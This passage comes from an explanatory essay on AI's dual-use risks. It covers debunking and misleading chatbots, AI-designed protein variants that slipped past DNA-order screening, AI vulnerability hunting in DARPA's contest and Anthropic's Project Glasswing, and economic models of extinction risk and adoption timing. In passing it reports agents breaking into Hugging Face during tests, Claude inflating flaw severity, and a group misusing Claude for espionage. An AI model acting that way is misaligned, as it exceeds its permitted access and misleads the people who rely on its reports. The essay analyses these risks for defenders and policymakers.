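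If people behave this way outside the experiment, false beliefs will spread from person to person less easily than corrections. But the participants didn't actually post anything, and a propagandist can have a capable model write and publish posts without persuading anyone first.

All these results concern people who were unsure at the start. Committed believers and firm skeptics might be harder to talk out of their views. The researchers also measured belief within minutes of the conversation. Because they rightly corrected everyone they had misled, they could not find out how long the harmful effect would have lasted.

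### Conspiracy theories in their first days

A chatbot that debunks an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of investigations. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (August 2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues reported how well chatbots did soon after an event, when little was known about it. They ran one experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The main analyses covered 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about the event.

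About half of the participants talked with a chatbot that tried to reduce their belief. Others read a list of 15 checked facts, and a third group debated with a chatbot whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the pet debate, the debunking chatbot lowered participants' belief in their own theory by about 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. It also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so the conversation gave people something they didn't get from reading.

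Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the chatbot used fewer facts when discussing that shooting than when discussing older theories. It more often urged people to hold off judgment and rely on credible sources. This approach can be used sooner, since it doesn't have to wait for an investigation, but it gives people less to believe in place of the theory. Unlike the Kirk conversations, the Trump conversations did not increase trust in the official explanation, which hardly existed yet.

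The evidence that people became more skeptical in general is weak. After a second assassination attempt on Trump two months later, those who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to think the truth would stay hidden from most people. But the conversations about Kirk had no significant effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan soon afterward. They appeared to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points a month later, but this result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had come back to answer.

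The helpful chatbot also made a serious mistake in 34 conversations, telling people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death. Only seven of those people were in the main analysis, and leaving them out did not change the immediate results. But the mistake shows that a system instructed to correct false beliefs can spread one. The chatbot would also be a problem if a conspiracy were real, because it is instructed to argue against the theory rather than find out whether it is true.

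Costello and colleagues tested only the helpful direction this time, so the study cannot show whether a misleading chatbot would work equally well in the days after an attack. They acknowledge that people could use the same approach to increase belief in conspiracy theories. They also note that it is hard to get people to talk to an AI system about them, a problem that recruiting participants for an experiment largely avoids.

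### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Protein-design software helps researchers develop medicines, but a design on a computer does nothing until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Many companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for genes that could produce dangerous proteins. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, October 2025) that freely available AI software could produce altered designs that the screening software often missed. Microsoft led the project, which included people from DNA companies and screening providers.

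According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated roughly 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Screening caught nearly all the originals but missed many altered versions. The researchers then worked with the providers on a fix.

Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one tool flagged only about 23% of the altered designs before the repair. After most providers upgraded their software, the average across the tools was 72%. Because the first figure describes a single tool and the second an average, the typical improvement may have been smaller than the difference between them.

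The upgraded tools still missed more than a quarter of all the altered designs, but they missed a much smaller share of those that seemed more likely to be dangerous. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports that after the upgrade the tools caught an average of 97% of the designs rated more likely, on computer measures, to work like the originals.

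Nobody made any of these proteins, so no laboratory has tested either the danger or the repair. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, said such a test would be a valuable check but treaties against biological weapons might rule it out, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University pointed out that turning a design into a working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. The trial with laboratory novices lends his point some support, since it found little uplift on its hardest steps.

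Attempts to order dangerous DNA also seem to be rare. James Diggans told WBHM that his company, Twist Bioscience, which sells DNA, had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. Diggans helped write the paper and is well informed, but his job gives him a stake in the matter. His count also leaves out any dangerous orders that screening missed.

Casadevall approved of the repair but asked what other weaknesses remained undiscovered. The repair also doesn't help with suppliers that don't screen orders.

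### Who has to build the protection

Both cases offered a protective use, as the dual-use reply predicts, but somebody had to decide to develop it. For the chatbots, this required little more than different instructions, and the researchers who wrote the misleading instructions also wrote the corrections. The protective work on DNA orders took much longer. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of quiet work before the team published anything.

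The protein-design software supplied examples of what the screening software missed, but people then had to improve the screening software, which was a separate program. Someone who wanted to do harm could have stopped after finding the gap. The researchers who had a drug-design program look for poisons also stopped once it had found some, though they did not intend harm.

The two kinds of protection also reach people differently. A DNA supplier that repairs its screening protects even people who have never heard of protein design. A chatbot that corrects false beliefs has to reach people one at a time, and someone who has just come to believe a false theory has little reason to look for a correction. So even if both sides are equally persuasive in an experiment, whichever reaches more people could have a large advantage outside it. A company that builds truthfulness into a popular chatbot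 avoids part of this problem, because its users don't have to seek out a correction.

Gaps remain where a developer's model will promote any theory or a DNA supplier does not screen orders. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, told reporters that protections should go into the protein-design tools themselves. That would stop some dangerous designs before anyone placed an order. But many of these tools are open source, and the copies people already have would stay unprotected.

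## Attack and defense in software

The DNA project repaired one gap in a few screening programs. In ordinary software, companies and volunteers now use AI to look for tens of thousands of flaws, and attackers can search the same programs with similar AI. Software security is therefore the largest real test of the dual-use reply, especially its claim about protection.

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another customer's records. Attackers and defenders find flaws in much the same way, by working out what the code does and noticing a case its programmers overlooked. A model that is good at this can therefore help either side.

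### What happens after someone finds a flaw

After the discovery, the two sides have different work to do. An attacker has to turn the flaw into a working attack and find a worthwhile target that still has it. Defenders have more steps to complete:

1. Someone checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder reports it privately to the people who maintain the software.
3. The maintainers write a repair, usually called a patch, and test that it breaks nothing else.
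4. They release a new version.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs it.

Users get no protection until the last step. A release can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because attackers learn from it that older copies have a flaw. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic's security team found that one of its models could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

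### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to test whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to do this in real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

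For the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, the organizers planted 63 flaws in programs with a total of 54 million lines of code. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The teams submitted repairs in an average of 45 minutes and spent about $152 per task. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found and 68% of all those planted, though DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found.

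They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws. DARPA then offered the finalists bonus prizes for work on important software, and by March 2026 they had found another 83 flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

These totals combine the results of seven systems, so it may be that no single system did as well. The contest also left out most of what happens after someone writes a repair. The organizers knew where the planted flaws were and could score an answer quickly, while a real maintainer has to determine whether a stranger's report is true and whether the proposed repair will cause problems elsewhere.

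Still, the result is encouraging about what unexceptional systems can do. The teams combined older security tools with language models of roughly the same generation as those that gave the laboratory novices little help. The models' mistakes mattered less here because a computer can test a suspected flaw or a proposed repair far faster than a novice can find out whether a virus has grown.

### Project Glasswing

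On April 7, 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and other selected organizations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, before the public could use it. Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits for using the model, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. One partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Most of the partners' findings were still secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders could not check the total.

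Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had already worked with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it repaired in all of 2025. Anthropic says that Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Repair is much easier for Mozilla because it controls its own code and employs people to fix it.

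Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for all its models' findings up to November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had thus repaired about one in eight of the reported flaws and one in 60 of the possible ones. They have released these 629 repairs, but Anthropic warns that many users may not have installed them.

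The share will probably rise because many of the reports were recent, so the older reports are more informative. In June, according to the Atlantic Council, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 repairs. Even if all 629 repairs known by November were for those flaws, 967 of the 1,596, or 61%, would still have had no known repair more than four months later. Some of those reports were probably wrong or duplicates, and Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers don't announce, but this is still a slow rate for a project meant to repair flaws before attackers find them.

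The delay comes mainly from a shortage of people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design repairs. By contrast, companies that scanned their own code with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, could decide what to fix and when, and they repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says Anthropic will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the repairs to users.

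### Disputes over the counts

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the software-flaw data company VulnCheck, has followed the project since it began. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he complained that the dashboard did not match Anthropic's public ledger, a separate list of individual flaws. VulnCheck's later *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger had gained only 15 fixes since September, while the dashboard's total had risen by more than 200. Either figure is a small share of what the models found.

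The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% as real. But Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything, so the 94.2% rate may not apply to those. In October it also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project and leaves its maintainers to judge the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used data-transfer program. Of 34 reports, 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. VulnCheck says the other nine were awaiting assessment.

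Claude also tends to exaggerate the severity of flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity grades, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A busy volunteer who trusted Claude's grades would not know which flaws to fix first.

Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly recorded flaws whose discovery could be credited to Anthropic. He takes this as evidence against the claim that these flaws are very dangerous. This criticism is harder to assess, because attackers would also have used few of the flaws if defenders had repaired them in time, which was the purpose of the project. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing how often attackers use comparable flaws that other people found.

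The security expert Bruce Schneier is also suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Both critics nevertheless accept that AI finds real flaws, and Garrity calls tools like Claude "incredibly valuable" for finding them.

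### How good the models are at attacking

The best independent evidence on how well AI can attack software comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began completing security tasks in 2025 that normally require more than ten years' experience.

Like METR, AISI tracks the length of task that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, a rate at which it would grow almost threefold in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster one.

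Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. The result is good evidence of skill, but the conditions were controlled, and a real company may have staff who notice an intruder and respond.

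Of these systems, Mythos Preview has the strongest claim to being better than most human experts. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports Anthropic's claim that AI models can now match or outperform all but the most elite people at finding software flaws. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said more cautiously that Mythos Preview had done things a senior security researcher could do. GPT-5.5 beat AISI's trends too, but that is a comparison with earlier models, not with people.

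A system that outperforms nearly all specialists is far above ordinary skill, though not quite superhuman, so these results support Transformer's warning about a system that excels in one dangerous area. They are poor evidence about systems with modest abilities. GTG-1002's espionage campaign is better evidence about those, because the group got useful work from a version of Claude that often made things up.

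### Giving defenders the model first

Glasswing is an example of restricted release, in which a developer gives a capable model first, or only, to chosen users, usually defenders. Ekins and his coauthors proposed something similar for drug-design software. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of a model like Mythos Preview. If such a model became public without those safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software much more cheaply. Restricted release is meant to give defenders time to repair the most important software before that happens.

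A developer can also restrict who uses a model and how. Anthropic lets security professionals whose identity it has verified use its models without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that from August, companies could have Claude Mythos 5 scan their code and receive the results, but could not give the model instructions directly. Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security work.

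Giving customers only the model's findings, rather than access to the model, makes misuse harder but also limits what honest customers can do. A hospital's security team, for example, could not ask the model follow-up questions about its own unusual network. The company that owns the model also decides who counts as a defender.

Restricted release mainly limits outsiders' access to a model. It does little to prevent accidents during a developer's own tests, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It also doesn't stop other companies from building similar models. When Glasswing began, Graham said people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available "in 6, 12, 24 months".

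### How much time defenders have

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot enforce safeguards on the copies. The head start from restricting a model's release therefore lasts at most until an open-weight model can do the same work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on security tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the open-weight models are much cheaper to run.

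Suppose a leading model finds a flaw today, and an open model will be able to find it in four months (120 days) or seven (210 days). Once maintainers release a repair, the share of computers without it halves every 30 days. This is the share still exposed when the open model catches up:

| Maintainers release the repair after | Exposed if the lag is 4 months | Exposed if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
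| 60 days | 25% | 3% |
| 150 days | 100% | 25% |
| never | 100% | 100% |

The head start helps defenders only to the extent that users install repairs before it ends. In the top row, shortening the lag from seven months to four raises the share of exposed computers from about 3% to 25%, even though the maintainers work just as quickly. In the middle row, with a four-month lag, defenders gain nothing from knowing about the flaw first.

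The number of flaws that maintainers repair matters at least as much. If they release repairs for half of the flaws after 60 days and never repair the rest, about 52% of the original exposure remains after seven months, and installing the repairs faster cannot bring that below 50%.

The lag is an average over AISI's tests and may be longer for the most difficult work. AISI and its US counterpart later tested another open model, Kimi K3, and found it still far behind the leading American models at developing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But it was better than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Defenders may have less time than the lag, because some attackers will get access to closed models, as GTG-1002 did.

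Anthropic no longer assumes that a flaw will stay secret for long, and it is shortening the time maintainers have before it publishes one. They now generally have 90 days after a report. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, they will have 30 days if the flaw is serious and 45 days otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says that as models improve, it more often sees several finders discover the same flaw independently.

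A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to act sooner and lets users learn about the problem sooner. But if maintainers are short of time, Anthropic may publish a flaw before a repair exists. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, including critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. That is sensible, since publishing early could be dangerous, but a longer period also uses up more of the defenders' head start on the systems where a successful attack could do the most damage.

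### The case that defenders gain more

Optimists think the present danger is temporary, because a program contains a limited number of flaws and a company can use AI to search for them before it releases the code, when no attacker has a copy. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end zero-days, which are flaws that attackers can use before the maintainers know about them. Defenders would then reach what Garfinkel and Dafoe call saturation.

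Firefox's record suggests that saturation takes more than one thorough search. Mozilla had fixed the flaws that Opus 4.6 found, and within months a stronger model found more than ten times as many. A model may find nothing only because it isn't good enough. If several new models, each stronger than the last, found hardly anything in the same code, that would be better evidence of saturation.

Defenders can also protect themselves from flaws they have not found. In a study described by TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*, Anthropic had Claude examine 25 open-source projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. The maintainers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to distant computers, then changed it so that people who had not logged in could no longer reach about 20% of its code. This keeps them from exploiting any flaws in that code,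 including undiscovered ones. It is one of the strongest arguments for the defenders, because attackers cannot similarly benefit from flaws that nobody has discovered.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University (2025) considered a much wider range of arguments. He collected nine reasons why attackers might have the advantage and nine why defenders might, then asked how better AI would affect each. For instance, defenders can design and monitor their own networks, while attackers can choose whom to strike and when, and can make do with less reliable tools. He also went through 48 claims about the nature of conflict between hackers and governments.

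Lohn concluded that the field is "too multifaceted for a single answer". AI will help attackers in some ways and defenders in others, and leave some things unchanged. The question is hard partly because "advantage" has several meanings. For example, a new tool might reduce the damage from a typical attack but require defenders to spend more, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that favors defense. Lohn calls his individual assessments preliminary, but his conclusion counts against the dual-use reply's claim that protection always comes with the danger.

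### Protection for small organizations

Even if defenders benefit overall, some may end up worse off. Lohn points out that smaller organizations cannot afford large security teams or the most talented specialists. Large technology companies and banks were among the first to get Mythos Preview. Criminals with a cheap open model could then target a school, a town's water company or a small manufacturer instead.

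This objection is partly too pessimistic, because small organizations also benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla fixes its software. A dental practice needs automatic updates more than access to Mythos. Anthropic's free scanning for open-source projects can also help these organizations, even if they don't know about it.

Small organizations remain exposed where security fixes are not installed automatically. Their staff may put off an update because it could interrupt work, or may depend on an old machine whose manufacturer no longer supplies updates. The open-source projects their software uses may have only a few volunteers to handle many vulnerability reports. More money for model credits would find more flaws, but these organizations need someone to write the fixes and install them.

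## Weighing the benefits against the danger

A town's water company may gain from AI that helps repair its software and lose from AI that helps criminals attack it. To judge whether it is better off overall, the company needs to know how large both effects are, not just that they exist.

The imaginary office whose program makes 100,000 decisions a year has the same problem. The program's benefits and harms balance when it is about 91% reliable. Above or below that point, it still helps some people and hurts others, so the fact that it helps some people doesn't show that the office should keep it.

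Harm to some people isn't enough reason for the office to scrap the program, either. At 90% reliability, the program causes $5 million in harm a year and provides $4.5 million in benefits. If staff caught 90% of the errors instead of half, the harm would fall to $1 million, and the program would be worth keeping as long as the extra checking cost less than $3.5 million a year.

This kind of accounting suits harm that is limited and frequent. It is much harder to apply to a small chance of killing everyone, but economists have tried to work out how much of that risk would be worth taking.

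### Trading growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. He asks how many years people should use it. To keep the mathematics simple, he treats all the growth and risk as happening at once, after which consumption stays constant forever if humanity survives.

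The answer depends on how much people gain from getting richer. Economists call a person's well-being utility, and Jones uses the formula

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ / (1 − γ).

Here *c* is what a person consumes, *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ is the curvature, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, utility has a ceiling. An average American today is at 6 on Jones's scale and could not get above 7 even with infinite consumption.

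Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI use therefore has an expected cost of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%, so it is worthwhile. But as people get richer they have more to lose, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ:

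| Curvature (γ) | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected cost is 12% of consumption, and people should not use the AI at all for any curvature in the table. Jones says he made up both risk figures. Since nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it.

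The decision also depends on how rich the people making it are. If γ is 2, people who consume half the US average value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption, so they would accept even the 2% risk. A poor country and a rich one could therefore disagree about using AI even if they agreed on all the facts about it.

### Longer lives and the cost of delay

In a second version of the model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking, comparing the AI with ordinary growth of 2% a year. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

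| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption would raise utility from 6 to 7, which could justify at most a one-in-seven risk. The figure in the table is half of that because ordinary growth would eventually bring some of the same gain. Longer lives make a much greater difference because extra years don't lose value as extra money does. If an AI prevents deaths, its benefit and its potential harm are both measured in lives.

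Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. But if the AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the extinction risk worse, because it could end humanity.

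The best argument against delay also rests on the possibility of longer lives. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing aging.

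He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Building it would raise average life expectancy even with a 96% chance that it killed everyone at once, since 4% of 1,400 years is 56 years. The break-even risk is about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%.

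When Bostrom assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, he finds that a delay is often worthwhile, usually one of less than ten years. The longest waits make sense when safety improves fairly slowly but enough to matter, because a short wait is enough if it improves quickly and waiting gains little if it hardly improves. In many of the cases he considers, he favors developing very capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

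In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although many of them care about future generations. Bostrom states this limit and leaves the wider question for later work. Haggstrom also doubts that people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but he is right that calculating life expectancy doesn't show what people want. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

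These objections count heavily against the 97% figure, but delay can still do harm. If AI would bring a cure five years sooner, waiting would harm the people who die during those five years. The argument against delay is strongest when there is good evidence that the AI would save lives, as there is for Waymo's taxis. It is much weaker for a cure for aging, which nobody has and which might not need superintelligence.

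People can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that US policymakers typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. In most of the cases he considered, Jones found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk would be justified, even ignoring the benefit to future generations. This result depends on finding safety work that lowers the risk.

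### Waiting to learn

If nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, people can also adopt it slowly and watch what happens. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. A disaster could involve disinformation, mass unemployment or cyberattacks, so it need not mean extinction.

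The damage rises in proportion to the new technology's productivity, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it. Some sectors cannot switch back after a disaster. For example, a school system that depends on chatbots might be unable to remove them even after finding that they harm learning.

In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. The estimated chance falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch to the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

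Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage would be one to five times what a sector produces with it. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, then under their formula about 3% of sectors switch within 20 years, 78% within 40 and all soon afterward. If the new technology grows at 3.8%, only about 30% should have switched after 40 years, and full adoption takes almost 60 years.

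A better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Its possible damage also grows faster, and most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

This result depends heavily on the model's 4% discount rate. When damage grows at 3.8% a year, discounting barely shrinks it. A permanent loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at that rate counts as $500 today, compared with $71 if it grows at 2.6%. The example also assumes that the two technologies start out equally good, so the earliest users gain almost nothing. If AI were already much better than what it replaced, more sectors should switch early.

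The case for waiting disappears if every sector can easily switch back, because people could then use the technology while it works and drop it if a disaster comes. If the damage is smaller than the benefits, some delay may still be worthwhile, but faster improvement in the technology becomes a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption can be best if rules or other measures prevent misuse.

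### When learning takes real use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, no matter how few people use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) considers the possibility that some harms appear only in real use. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a drug is toxic, but they can't easily find out there how a new social media program will change the behavior of millions of people.

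Suppose a system brings $10 million a year in benefits at full scale, but there is a 35% chance that it also does $30 million a year in damage. Full use for one year reveals for certain whether the damage is real, and half-scale use has half that chance. These are the expected gains over two years, ignoring discounting:

| Use in the first year | If people can withdraw it | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
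| None | $0 | $0 |
| Half scale | $2.75 million | $1 million |
| Full scale | $6 million | −$1 million |

In the first year at full scale, the expected damage is $10.5 million (35% of $30 million), which exceeds the expected benefit by $0.5 million. But if people can withdraw the system, what they learn that year lets them avoid damage in the second year if it is harmful and keep the benefits if it is safe. If they can't withdraw it, they should start smaller. Never trying the system would avoid all the damage, but they would not find out whether it is safe, as it probably is.

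Both models assume that somebody notices the harm and acts on it. Michigan's agency ignored early evidence against its fraud software, while the Swedish breast-screening researchers set up their trial to find missed cancers. Adopting a system quickly to learn about it makes sense only if someone is collecting evidence and can stop its use.

### What the models say about modest systems

Jones and Bostrom weigh extinction against enormous benefits. A modest system is unlikely to make the economy grow by 10% a year or let people live for centuries, so their calculations don't support taking similarly large risks with weaker AI. Acemoglu and Lensman's lower estimate, for example, is that the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth. By Jones's rule, that gain would justify a yearly extinction risk of at most 0.1%.

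Jones also assumes that danger and benefit go together, since he thinks AI is most likely to threaten humanity if it can also greatly raise living standards. This is close to the dual-use reply, but it concerns very powerful AI, so it has little bearing on a system that causes harm because it doesn't work.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model applies better to existing systems because it includes harms short of extinction. But its link between productivity and damage fits misuse better than error. A better tool helps a criminal more, but it also usually makes fewer mistakes, provided its owners don't give it more access or remove its checkers. People might still be right to wait until a program is reliable enough, but the faster it improves, the sooner they can start using it.

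Errors in everyday systems also happen often, so people can learn about them without waiting 20 years for a disaster. A few months of well-checked decisions may be enough to show whether a benefits program is safe to use, but not to reveal harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of public trust.

### Rules by use and rules by ability

Companies have a reason to adopt AI faster than is good for society, because they receive the benefits but often bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong places first. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-written disinformation that badly harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax on each sector's use of AI could correct these problems, but the government would need to know how much damage to expect in each sector. A simpler policy would let low-risk sectors adopt AI freely and make high-risk ones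 wait.

They see support for this approach in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems largely by use. According to National Law Review, high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the requirements for these uses, including risk management, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and an assessment that the system meets the rules. A simple program that screens job applicants can therefore be subject to the same requirements as a very advanced one.

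These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the amendment moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

The postponement gives companies more time to prepare and may let useful systems reach people sooner. But people rejected by a faulty hiring program will have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the areas with the most potential damage should be the last to adopt a new technology, whereas the postponement lets companies adopt and keep using AI in high-risk areas before the safeguards apply.

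OpenAI, Anthropic and some other developers have frameworks based instead on what a model can do. They test their models for dangerous abilities in particular domains, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model can cross a threshold before anyone outside the company has used it, and can do so even if it is mediocre at everything else. The developer can then restrict the release so that the ability remains available to people who need it for defense.

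A threshold of this kind would not have stopped Michigan's fraud software, which had no dangerous ability in biology or hacking. Rules about use suit that sort of harm better, because they apply where a system has power over people. But they do little to stop a criminal who asks a capable model for help, because he will ignore requirements such as a risk assessment. The frameworks also leave much of the decision to a company that profits from releasing the model, whereas the Act is legally binding.

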